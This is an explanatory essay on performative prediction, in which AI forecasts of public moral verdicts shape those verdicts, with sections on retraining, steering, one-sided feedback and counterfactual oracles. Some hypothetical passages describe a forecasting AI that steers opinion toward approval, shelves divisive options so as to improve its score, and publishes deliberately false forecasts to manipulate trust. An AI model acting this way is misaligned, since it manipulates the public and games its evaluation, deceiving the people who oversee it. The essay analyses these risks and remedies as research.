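Calibration does not guarantee low performative risk. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases given a 70% chance happen. The randomizing algorithm in Perdomo's 2025 paper can come close to calibration however people react. The paper also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that are calibrated in a strong enough sense are performatively stable. Such forecasts can still have the highest performative risk of all.

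In Perdomo's example, the result is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. For verdicts, a forecast of 30% acceptance would lead to 31%, and a forecast of 80% would lead to 79%. No single forecast comes true, but a forecaster can again match outcomes on average by choosing at random between 50% and a figure just above it.

These forecasts are nearly perfectly calibrated but have an average squared error of about 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the public could get the same error by always forecasting 50%. The forecasts explain none of the variation in verdicts. A forecast of 0% leads to 1% acceptance, and a forecast of 100% leads to 99%. Both have an average squared error of 0.01.

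Perdomo concludes that good prediction requires steering as well as accuracy. This makes sense for predictions of illness, where doctors and patients want the prediction to change the outcome. For moral verdicts, the forecaster lowers its error by turning an evenly divided public into a nearly unanimous one, and unanimous rejection scores exactly as well as unanimous approval. The example also works only if the public has almost no opinion of its own. Except at the jump, acceptance rises by a full point for each point the forecast rises, about seven times the average slope in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment.

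### Trying forecasts on the public

A forecaster can see how the public reacts to a forecast only after publishing it. To choose the optimal forecast, it also has to know how people would have reacted to the alternatives. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that finding the optimum requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when the map is very smooth. Kim and Perdomo note that without any assumptions about the reaction, the only way to find the optimum is to try every available model.

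One approach is to publish slightly different forecasts, see which has the lower error, and move in that direction. In the invented example, the risk at 61% is 0.001 below the risk at 60%, and the forecaster would need to survey about 85,000 people after each forecast for that difference to be twice its typical sampling error. Comparing 30% with 90% would take fewer than 200 people after each forecast. The most informative trials therefore move opinion most, and they use the forecasts that the forecaster has the least reason to believe.

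*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several methods that search for lower performative risk in small steps. One of them can be used without knowing the loss function, but it is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes make little difference to the risk. If the risk has several local minima, such a point may be far from the best one.

A forecaster can rule out some forecasts without trying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Meena Jagadeesan and co-authors that does this by using the full data from each deployment instead of only the score. Suppose the forecaster has published 60% and knows that the slope cannot exceed 0.5. Against the current public, a forecast of 0% would have an error of 0.60. Publishing it could lower acceptance by at most 30 points, which would reduce the error by at most 0.30, so the error would still be at least 0.30, worse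 than the current 0.24. The forecaster can rule out every forecast below 10% in the same way, but none of the higher ones.

Miller and colleagues propose a faster method for cases where the reaction has a simple form. The forecaster deploys randomly chosen models, estimates from the results how the data respond, and then calculates the optimal model without further trials. In their simulation of loan applicants who reacted very weakly, this method needed a few thousand observations, while a small-step method had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining. When applicants reacted strongly, the faster method lost only a little accuracy, but the researchers could not get the small-step method to work.

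In the first stage, a forecaster predicting an acceptance share would publish random percentages, like the ones in Rothschild and Malhotra's survey. The forecaster could run this experiment on volunteers to avoid misleading the public, but they might react differently from the public. A straight line fitted to moderate forecasts could also be badly wrong about extreme ones.

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm learns a single model, which they call a performative omnipredictor, from an experiment that assigns predictions to people at random and records their features and outcomes. The model can supply a nearly optimal decision rule for any of a chosen set of losses, including ones with opposite aims. A company that ran such an experiment to make its forecasts more accurate could therefore reuse the same model to find the forecasts that most increase approval.

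### Rewarding approval itself

So far, steering has been a by-product of rewarding accuracy, but a developer can also reward a particular outcome directly. Kim and Perdomo give the example of the loss 1 − y. If y is 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable," a forecaster with this loss does best by maximizing acceptance, and its prediction affects its score only by changing people's verdicts.

This forecaster would publish 100% to either of the two publics above, while a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would publish 100% to the first and 0% to the skeptical one. Someone who saw only the forecast for the first public could not tell which loss the developer had used.

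A mixture of the two aims can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose the loss is (y − p)² + w(1 − y), where w is the weight on approval. For the skeptical public, the performative risk is

0.20 + 0.1p + w(0.80 − 0.5p).

When w, the weight on approval, is below 0.2, the optimal forecast is 0% and 20% accept the service. When w is above 0.2, the optimal forecast is 100% and 70% accept it. A small change in w could therefore move acceptance by 50 percentage points.

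This weight would not affect the result of retraining. Once a poll is in, the term w(1 − y) is the same whatever the next forecast is, so refitting still sets the forecast to the poll result and settles at 40%. Miller and colleagues show that, in general, adding a term that depends only on outcomes can change the optimal models but not the stable ones. They see this as a weakness of retraining, because a bank might reasonably want a model that predicts defaults accurately and also keeps them rare. For a company forecasting moral opinion about its own product, it could be an advantage, since the company's wish for approval would not influence the retrained forecast.

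### How much power a forecaster has

The gain from steering depends on how far the forecaster can move people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) introduced a measure of this for companies that run algorithms such as video recommenders. Each action the company could take would change people's data by some average amount per person. Performative power, P, is the largest of these averages.

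For verdicts, the change is 1 if a person switches sides and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example now publishes 60%, and that anyone who reacts moves in the same direction as the forecast. Publishing 0% would change 30% of verdicts and publishing 100% would change 20%, so P is 0.30. If some people moved against the forecast, the change in the acceptance share would be smaller than the share of people who switched sides.

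Hardt and colleagues proved that an optimal model's performative risk is at most 4L_z P below that of a model fitted to existing data. In this example the bound is 4 × 1 × 0.30 = 1.2, which is uninformative because squared error cannot exceed 1. The actual gain is 0.04. The result is more useful when the forecaster has no performative power, because it then shows that steering opinion gains the forecaster nothing over fitting a model to existing data.

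Companies can have considerable power over some kinds of behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a rough calculation, based on experiments and some assumed figures, that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a competing shopping-comparison site through its search rankings. But clicking on a different link is much easier than changing a moral opinion.

Personalization can increase this power. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 85% of people follow forecasts with a slope of 0.2 and 15% react against them with a slope of −0.25. Changing one public figure from 0% to 100% would raise acceptance by about 13 points. A system that could tell the two groups apart could show each group 0% or 100%, whichever moved acceptance in the desired direction, and so shift overall acceptance across a range of about 21 points. Sorting people this accurately would probably be hard, because AI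 predicts individuals' answers poorly, as discussed earlier.

Competition reduces power. Morgenstern observed in 1928 that a single dominant forecast and several competing ones would affect events differently. In a simple model from Hardt and colleagues, power falls to zero with only two companies. People change their features, at some cost, to qualify for a service, and choose the company that offers the better deal. Each company ends up with the lowest requirement it can afford, and neither can demand more without losing its customers.

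Forecasts of moral opinion don't fit that model well, because people don't usually choose a forecast by comparing what it costs them. A second model from the same paper is closer. Each person follows one of several companies at random, and all the companies have the same loss. Applied to the invented example, with each forecaster choosing its best forecast given the others' and scored on the whole public, it gives these results:

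| Number of forecasters | Forecast each one publishes | Acceptance that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 60.6% |

A second forecaster removes most of the exaggeration, because each one is penalized in full for a false forecast but moves only half the public. Hardt and colleagues prove that as the number of companies grows, the outcome approaches a stable point. The stable point in this example is 60%, so competition would not return acceptance to the original 45%. They also show that companies that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Ten forecasters that coordinated, perhaps because the same investors owned them, would all publish 100%.

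## When the forecaster also creates the options

So far, the forecaster has mostly influenced verdicts by publishing a number. An AI that designs services or helps run a company could also act on its own forecast, launching the options it expects people to accept and shelving the rest. Suppose the AI launches the simulation service whenever it forecasts at least 50% acceptance, and withdraws it if a later forecast falls below 50%. People then react both to the published forecast and to whether the service is available.

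### Creation thresholds

People might come to like the service once it exists, as San Franciscans did with the bottle ban. Or they might like the idea until a neighbor starts talking to a simulated husband every evening. The table describes an invented public of each kind. As before, p is the published forecast.

| | Acceptance if the service exists | Acceptance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Warming public | 0.30 + 0.5p | 0.10 + 0.5p |
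| Souring public | 0.20 + 0.5p | 0.30 + 0.5p |

With the warming public, two forecasts come true. If the AI forecasts 60%, it launches the service and 60% accept it. If it forecasts 20%, it does not launch, and 20% accept the idea. Retraining leads to one or the other depending on the first survey. If 51% accept the idea in that survey, the AI launches, acceptance in the next survey is 55.5%, and the forecast rises to 60%. If 49% accept it, the AI does not launch, acceptance in the next survey is 34.5%, and the forecast falls to 20%. Ordinary sampling error could therefore determine both the verdict and whether the service exists.

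In the earlier example, there could be several stable forecasts only if people reacted far more strongly to published numbers than any experiment has found. With a creation threshold, there can be several even if the public never sees the forecast. If 47% would accept the service before it exists and 53% afterward, a forecast of either number comes true, because a forecast of 47% prevents the launch and a forecast of 53% causes it.

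If the public sours on the service once it exists, no forecast comes true. While the service exists, only a forecast of 40% would match the poll, but the AI would withdraw the service at 40%. If it doesn't exist, only 60% would match, and the AI would then launch it. Starting from 45%, retraining gives forecasts of 52.5%, 46.3%, 53.1% and 46.6%. The forecasts eventually alternate between about 46.7% and 53.3%, so the AI keeps launching the service in one round and withdrawing it in the next.

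Jumps at a cutoff also occur in practice. Wisconsin public schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo note that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

Randomizing would make the forecasts right on average, but the AI would be deciding at random whether a service exists. A gradual launch might be easier to defend. Suppose the AI offers the service in no towns at a forecast of 40%, in every town at 60%, and in a proportionate share of towns in between. If the souring public reacts in proportion to the number of towns, acceptance is 50% after any forecast in that range. Retraining then settles at 50% after one poll, with the service in half the towns. The same policy would fail with the warming public, since even a first survey of 55% would lead down to 20%.

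### Options that nobody gets to try

Pollsters can ask about a service that doesn't exist, as these examples assume, but people will be judging a description. Nobody can judge the service from experience until someone builds it, so an AI that forecasts rejection and shelves the service never finds out whether it was wrong.

Machine-learning researchers call this one-sided feedback. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) gives its older name, "apple tasting", because you have to bite an apple to learn whether it is good. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) found that a model in this position may keep rejecting good cases, however long the feedback continues.

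Retraining can make the hidden errors worse. Suppose half the public would accept each of 100 new options after living with it. The AI forecasts 60% acceptance for 50 of them and 40% for the rest, and creates only the first 50. Polls then find 50% acceptance for each option it created, so retraining lowers all its forecasts by ten points. The forecasts for the created options are now correct, but those for the others have dropped to 30%, twice as far off as before. No one can poll people's experience of options that were never created, so the retraining appears to have fixed the forecasts completely.

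Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, brought this problem into the performative framework. Their counterexample can be pictured as lending. All applicants would repay, but the model is so simple that it can raise its estimate for one group only by lowering it for another. It can only underrate the larger group, which contains nine in ten applicants. If every outcome were visible, the model's best estimate would be a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. But if it starts out even slightly in favor of the smaller group, only that group gets loans. They all repay, and retraining pushes the model as far in their favor as it can go, even though nobody reacts to the model.

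They remedy this by setting upper and lower bounds on the chance of a good outcome for each rejected case, then training the model against roughly the worst outcome within those bounds. Under certain conditions, this keeps the model within a limited distance of the one that full information would have produced, though it doesn't guarantee that retraining settles. The distance shrinks when the model rejects fewer cases or the bounds are tighter. In a simulation of lending, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome visible.

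Tight bounds would be hard to justify for a truly new option. If the only safe bounds are 0% and 100%, the method gives a forecast of 50% under squared error, which is just enough to launch the simulation service.

The AI could instead build a few options that it expects people to reject, to learn from their reactions. A bank that tests its predictions this way risks money, but an AI would expose people to something it expects most of them to find wrong. A small trial with volunteers would be more defensible, though volunteers probably like the options more than most people do.

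### Choosing options that are easy to predict

An AI that chooses which options exist can also reduce its error without learning anything about the public. Both self-confirming forecasts for the warming public are exactly right, but their performative risks differ. The error from disagreement is 0.24 at 60% acceptance and 0.16 at 20%. People agree more at 20%, where most reject the service, so an AI trained to minimize this error would leave the service unbuilt, even though most people would have accepted it.

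Developers might score the AI only on the options it creates, since those are the ones people have experienced. This would let the AI keep difficult cases out of its record. Suppose it has ideas for ten options, and five would get 95% acceptance and five 55%. If it creates all ten and forecasts each share perfectly, its average squared error against individual verdicts is 0.15. If it instead publishes 49% for the divisive five, it doesn't have to build them, and its average error falls to 0.05.

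Scoring forecasts against the poll result removes the incentive to exaggerate, but an AI that also creates the options would still score better by making slight variations on familiar products, whose acceptance it can predict to within a few points, than by making something unlike anything in its training data. It might also redesign the simulation service until it resembled an ordinary photo album. People might well prefer the photo album, but the AI's score would improve whether they did or not.

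Hardt and Mendler-Dünner come closest to this problem when they describe how a platform can steer consumption toward patterns that suit its objectives. They don't consider a forecaster that also creates the options being judged, so the argument here extends theirs.

### A public with a memory

The basic framework treats every forecast as if it were the first, which is even less realistic when the AI has already changed what people live with. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, written d′ = Tr(d; θ). The new data distribution d′ depends on the previous distribution d as well as the deployed model θ. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model is the best fit for the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use.

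One of their examples is a population that adjusts gradually. To apply it to the original invented public, suppose that a fifth of people reconsider the service each year and the rest keep last year's verdict:

acceptance this year = 0.8 × acceptance last year + 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.5p).

The stable forecast is still 60%, but yearly retraining takes 26 years to get within a point of it, instead of four. Acceptance rises only from 45% to 46.5% in the first year, so the initial forecast of 45% already looks nearly right. If the AI published the eventual 60% immediately, only 48% would accept the service a year later. The forecast that would come true after one year is 46.7%. Anyone publishing a forecast therefore has to state which year it is for.

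Memory can also prevent retraining from settling at all. In another of their examples, each outcome equals 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, so each outcome becomes 1 + 2ε × (previous outcome). Retraining then settles only if ε is below ½, whereas without memory it would settle for any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of past data as well as the effect of the model.

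That condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Retraining settles for the slowly changing public above, even though that public fails the condition because 80% of last year's acceptance carries over. Opinions that mostly persist from year to year would usually fail it for the same reason, so the theorem is little help in judging whether retraining would settle for moral verdicts.

Brown and colleagues also studied groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. In a simulation of loan applicants, one group reacted immediately, another one round late and a third two rounds late. Waiting for all three to catch up before retraining meant fewer retrainings when reactions were weak or moderate, but it always took longer overall. In the first ten rounds, the fastest group received predictions about 2% more favorable than the slowest group did, with or without the wait. If some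 communities hear about a forecast years after others, a national poll will mix reactions to several forecasts.

### Trust that depends on past accuracy

How strongly people react to a forecast may depend on how accurate the forecaster has been. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) models this with a game in which a group avoids a likely loss only if enough members give something up to cooperate. Each player sees a forecast of what the others will do and also has their own expectation. After each round, players trust the forecaster more if the forecast gave the actual result a higher probability than their own expectation did.

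Bayes' rule determines how much trust changes. Take someone who starts out evenly split between trusting the forecaster and trusting their own guess, which is always 50%. The forecaster gives a 90% chance that a majority will accept some option, and a majority does. After three such forecasts, the person's trust has risen from 50% to 85%. If the next 90% forecast were wrong, trust would fall to 54%.

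This protects people from a forecaster that is often wrong, but not from one that is right because it changed the outcome. Suppose the slope of R grows from 0.1 to 0.5 as trust grows, and that a forecast of 30% leads to 45% acceptance whatever the slope. The stable forecast then moves from 46.7% to 60%. The forecaster could be accurate throughout, so nobody would have reason to trust it less. As noted earlier, an AI advisor's bad record made little difference to its influence in one experiment, so trust may matter less for real people than in this model.

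Góis and colleagues also found that seeking accuracy can lead to bad outcomes. In their game, a person benefits from cooperating only if exactly one more cooperator is needed. When everyone trusts the forecast and belongs to the same group, people conclude from almost any forecast that their own help is unnecessary or useless. Nobody cooperates, so the next forecast is that nobody will, and it comes true. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the group grows, even though a forecast of exactly enough cooperation would also have come true.

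A forecaster that maximizes welfare can do better, but sometimes only by publishing forecasts that turn out wrong. In a three-person version, the best strategy was to publish slightly false forecasts, which reduced people's trust, and then rebuild that trust. At certain settings, the fastest way to rebuild it was to bring about a surprising result that the forecaster had predicted. An AI that creates options could easily do this by forecasting that people will like a few products, launching them, and being proved right before it publishes a forecast about a divisive one.

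Accuracy can also change who is in the data. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of groups in a population depends on how accurately the model predicts each group. If the AI polled only its users, and the people whose verdicts it predicted badly stopped using it, its measured error would fall without anyone changing their mind.

### Late verdicts and permanent options

Retraining requires verdicts, and some take decades to form. People may welcome the simulation service in its first year and regret it after a generation of children has grown up with simulated grandparents. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if a population takes years to adjust and the only data come from real deployments, finding a good model may take too long to be practical, and they know of no solution.

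If each settled verdict took 20 years, the four refits in the original invented example would take 80 years. At ten options a year, the AI would create 200 options from the same untested model before the first settled verdict arrived. It could retrain on one-year polls instead, but it would then learn to create options that people like for a year, whether or not they still like them after 20.

A company can shut down the simulation service, but no one could recall an engineered mosquito that had spread in the wild. If the souring public faced a permanent option, the cycle of launches and withdrawals would stop after the first launch. The forecasts would run 45%, 52.5%, 46.3%, 43.1% and so on down to 40%. They would end up perfectly accurate, but a majority would object to something the AI could no longer undo.

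Brown and colleagues assume that if the same model stays in use, the public eventually reaches the same state whatever happened before, so their results don't cover permanent options. With a permanent option, a forecast of 45% leads to 42.5% acceptance if the option already exists and 52.5% if it doesn't, however long that forecast is repeated.

Random errors add up as well. If an AI reconsiders a rejected option every year, and has a 10% chance each time of overestimating acceptance enough to launch it, the chance of a launch within ten years is 65%. Requiring two independent forecasts to agree would reduce this to about 10%, but models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A higher threshold for permanent options would also help, but would leave more good ones untried.

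### Simulations of people and AI changing together

Researchers have simulated how AI systems and human values shape each other over time, though not with forecasts of acceptance shares or an AI that creates options. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical text from 1221 to 2022 to train two versions of Llama 3 for each century from the 13th to the 21st, as stand-ins for the people of that time. They measured each model's values on 19 scales, using questions about moral choices and worldviews.

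In the prediction task, an AI learned from each century's answers in turn and scored higher the closer its own values came to those of later centuries. In the coevolution task, the AI also influenced simulated people. At each of nine steps, the researchers trained the simulated people on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers. The score depended on how close the simulated people's values came to those of later centuries.

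Some of the AIs learned only the latest values, while others extrapolated from past changes. Their best prediction scores were close: 31.7 out of 45 for learning the latest values and 31.3 for extrapolating. In the coevolution task, the best scores were 38.6 and 39.0, respectively. Several attempts to extrapolate with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, failed because the AI stopped following instructions.

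These results are hard to interpret, and the researchers called them exploratory. The experiments used only the smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. The simulated people reflected historical values weakly, and some of their moral views barely differed across nine centuries, which would make high scores easy to get. All of them started from a modern language model. The scores compare training methods, so they don't show whether the AI sped up or slowed moral change compared with having no AI. In the published pseudocode for the coevolution task, the AI learns from each century's original model instead of the people it has influenced, so its influence never enters its training data.

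*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the full loop and defines lock-in as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched. In its mathematical model, an AI and a group of people estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy observations and tell the AI what they believe, and the AI replies with a combination of everyone's beliefs. The people treat this answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

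The outcome depends on λ₁, the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂, each person's trust in the AI. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, everyone becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The limit resembles the one for retraining, since both depend on whether a disturbance shrinks or grows each time it goes around the loop. Unlike an acceptance share, though, the quantity being estimated here has a correct value that the AI can't change.

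The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model read everyone's opinion and sent back a summary, which the simulated people were told to trust to a set degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on each topic converged to about 0.1 or 0.9. But the simulated people never talked to each other or encountered new evidence, and they were all copies of one model, so they may have drifted toward opinions the model already tended to produce.

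For evidence about real people, the researchers analyzed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. They looked for changes at three dates when an updated model replaced an older one. After each update, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages became more downward on the main measure. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers could not rule out other causes, and people can write about fewer topics without agreeing more about any of them.

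## Measuring and limiting a forecaster's influence on verdicts

An accurate record does not show whether a forecaster foresaw public opinion or influenced it. Medicine has the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that predict which patients will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct.

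### Why past forecasts are not enough

Suppose an AI has published acceptance forecasts for 500 new products, each time repeating the result of a preliminary survey, and later polls match the forecasts closely. The surveys may have been accurate and the forecasts may have had no effect, or people may have reacted to the forecasts, moving acceptance halfway from the survey result to the published figure. Both explanations fit all 500 polls because the AI always published the survey result. They predict different poll results only if the AI publishes a different figure. If acceptance was 45% in a survey and the AI published 55%, acceptance in the next poll would be 45% under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

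Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. If a model always makes the same prediction for the same features, its record cannot be used to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the features without further assumptions. In a simulation based on census income data, the three researchers made each person's outcome depend partly on a prediction, then trained a second model on the features, predictions and outcomes. The second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions. When they changed the predictions, it did worse than a model trained without any predictions.

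Adding random noise to the original predictions let the second model recover the true effect. Even a little noise was enough, although the simulation had 200,000 cases to learn from. The method can measure the effect only of predictions that had some chance of being made. A forecaster that randomly adds or subtracts a few points can learn how people react to small changes, but not how they would react to a forecast of 100%.

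A forecaster of moral verdicts would have far fewer cases. Suppose the AI tosses a coin for each option to decide whether to publish a figure 5 points above or 5 points below its best forecast. At a slope of 0.14, the average in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, the higher figures raise acceptance by 1.4 points relative to the lower ones. If the AI's best forecasts typically miss by 10 points, it needs about 800 options before that difference is twice its standard error. Shifting the forecasts by 20 points would reduce this to about 50 options, but then the AI would knowingly publish very misleading figures.

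The AI could instead publish different figures in different towns, but people in different towns talk to each other. Suppose a 10-point rise in a town's own forecast raises acceptance there by 1 point, and the same rise in every other town's forecast adds half a point through friends and relatives. Comparing towns would give a slope of 0.10, while the slope for a national forecast would be 0.15. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang assume that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else's outcome, and they note that without this assumption, changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from changing everyone's.

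Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a launch without randomization. If an AI launches every option with a forecast of at least 50%, options with forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% should be almost identical except that only the second kind exists. A jump in acceptance between them would measure the effect of a launch, provided that everything else changes smoothly around the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it measures the effect only near the cutoff.

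All of these methods need a record of what the forecaster predicted, and according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, benchmark datasets rarely include one.

### A test in Wisconsin schools

The largest real test of this kind concerns the Wisconsin system that predicts whether students will graduate. It ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an effective warning system should make self-negating predictions, because schools help the students it flags.

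Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used data on about 215,000 students to study a system that predicts their risk of not graduating on time. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above and just below a cutoff.

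| Change in label | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The high-risk label may have helped substantially or not at all. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction*, an overview of work by Hardt's group, concludes that the system showed no effect, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. If the effect was small, one reason may be that nobody told schools exactly what to do with the scores. Nobody systematically recorded what help students received, so researchers can't tell whether the help failed or students never received any.

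The study also shows that simply comparing forecasts with outcomes can overstate the effect of warnings. The scores consistently understated students' chances. Of the White students to whom the system gave about a 35% chance of graduating, roughly 80% graduated. The warnings' effect at the cutoff was about a tenth as large as this gap, which suggests that most of the gap was ordinary forecasting error. But the cutoff comparison provides little evidence about students with scores that low.

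Moral verdicts would be harder to study this way, because the comparison needs many cases near a cutoff. An acceptance share varies less than one student's yes-or-no outcome, which reduces the number of cases needed. But if shares typically vary by 10 points, an AI would still need more than 100 options near the cutoff to match the precision of the Wisconsin study, which was inconclusive.

### A consulted panel and the wider public

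A company could test its AI's forecasts on a panel before publishing them. This works badly if the panel and the public react differently. Suppose that 45% of each would accept the simulation service without a forecast. The panel trusts the AI and reacts as in the invented example, so retraining on its answers settles on a forecast of 60%. The public resents being told what it will think, and its response is R(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p. When the company publishes the 60% forecast, only 30% of the public accepts the service.

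*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the worst case for learning from a sample, in which predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population. The panel members were a fair sample at the start, but the forecasts made them unrepresentative.

The researchers proved limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. The limits loosen as more of the sample reacts, so a forecaster that changes its panel more can learn less from it. They advise using the model fitted to the original sample, before anyone reacted, and using the later reactions only to estimate how much the population will change. In the example, the forecaster would publish 45% and 37.5% of the public would then accept the service, so the forecast would miss by 7.5 points instead of 30.

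That cautious advice isn't always best. If the public reacted exactly as the panel did, the retrained forecast of 60% would be correct, while the original 45% would miss by 7.5 points.

The share of panel members who change their verdicts after seeing a forecast gives a rough limit on the forecast's effect in the population. If 100 of 1,000 members change theirs, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 11.6% for the population, with 95% confidence. National acceptance could then move by at most 11.6 points in either direction. This assumes that the public is as likely to react as the panel, but people who join a panel may pay more attention to forecasts. The 100 would also include people who changed their answers for no particular reason, as many did in the kidney experiments. Comparison with a second panel that never sees a forecast would show how many of the changes the forecast caused.

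Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their results with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had changed in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. The researchers calculated that a model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. For comparison, always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.69. Sampling accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.3 limit, and possible reactions to the predictions accounted for the other 0.29. The guarantee is therefore weak even when only 3% of a sample changes, because it has to cover the worst case.

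### Margins of error and changing opinion

Repeated forecasts also make ordinary margins of error too small, because each forecast carries one poll's sampling error into the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives how these errors accumulate over rounds of retraining. In its experiments, conventional confidence regions often missed the stable point at far higher rates than they should have, even after many rounds.

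How much this matters depends on the slope. In the invented example, if a pollster surveys 1,000 people and reports the usual 95% margin around the result, that margin would include the stable 60% only about 91% of the time. With the same stable point and a slope of 0.9, the margin would include that point about 61% of the time. At the measured slope of 0.14, it would do so almost exactly 95% of the time, as intended.

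The correction requires an estimate of how strongly the data respond to the model. Gao and colleagues obtain this estimate by deploying slightly altered models, which is again a kind of randomized forecast. The corrected margin describes uncertainty about the stable point, which may be far from what people would have thought without any forecasts.

Opinion may also change for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test to distinguish these changes from those caused by predictions. The test divides cases into groups, assigns each group a prediction regardless of what the model would have predicted, and swaps the predictions at set intervals. If the data repeatedly shift along with the assigned predictions, the predictions are probably the cause. To test its influence on verdicts, an AI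 might publish high forecasts for grief services and low ones for gene-edited pets for a year, then do the opposite.

The test worked well on artificial data when the predictions had strong effects. Detecting weak effects took long trials, and the test detected fewer effects when more of the cases went to an ordinary model. When there was no effect, it falsely detected one in up to 20% of runs. A year is also a very short trial for moral opinion, and throughout it the AI would be publishing figures chosen without regard to the truth.

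### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Measuring influence doesn't remove the incentive to use it. One way to remove it is to make sure that influence can never improve the forecaster's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design for an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions:

1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it.
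2. In a small fraction of cases, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
3. In all other cases the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Readers can't affect the oracle's score, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion because its causal diagram has no path from the world in which people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

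The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so if a company would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. In the simulation-service example, such a forecaster would publish 45%, and 52.5% would then accept the service. The forecaster could avoid misleading readers by labeling the figure as an estimate of what opinion would be without a forecast, if they noticed the label.

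The design is hard to use when the AI acts on its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. Likewise, a forecast of how people will judge the simulation service after launch can be scored only if someone launches the service without looking at the forecast. The company would sometimes launch services that the AI expects most people to reject, which it would also have to do to avoid one-sided feedback.

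Late verdicts make scores scarce. An AI that forecasts the verdicts on ten options a year and hides 1% of its forecasts would hide one every ten years on average. If that verdict then took 20 years to settle, the first score would arrive after about 30 years, and nobody could use the hidden forecast until then.

Other forecasters also complicate this remedy. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict a world that the second has influenced. If three companies each hid 1% of their forecasts independently, all three would hide their forecasts for the same option only one time in a million. The remedy is therefore easier to use when one forecaster dominates, although that is also when its published forecasts have the most influence.

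*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only in the model the AI uses for planning, so real answers don't have to stay hidden. But the AI then needs an accurate model of a public that has seen no forecast, which would be hard to learn in a world full of forecasts.

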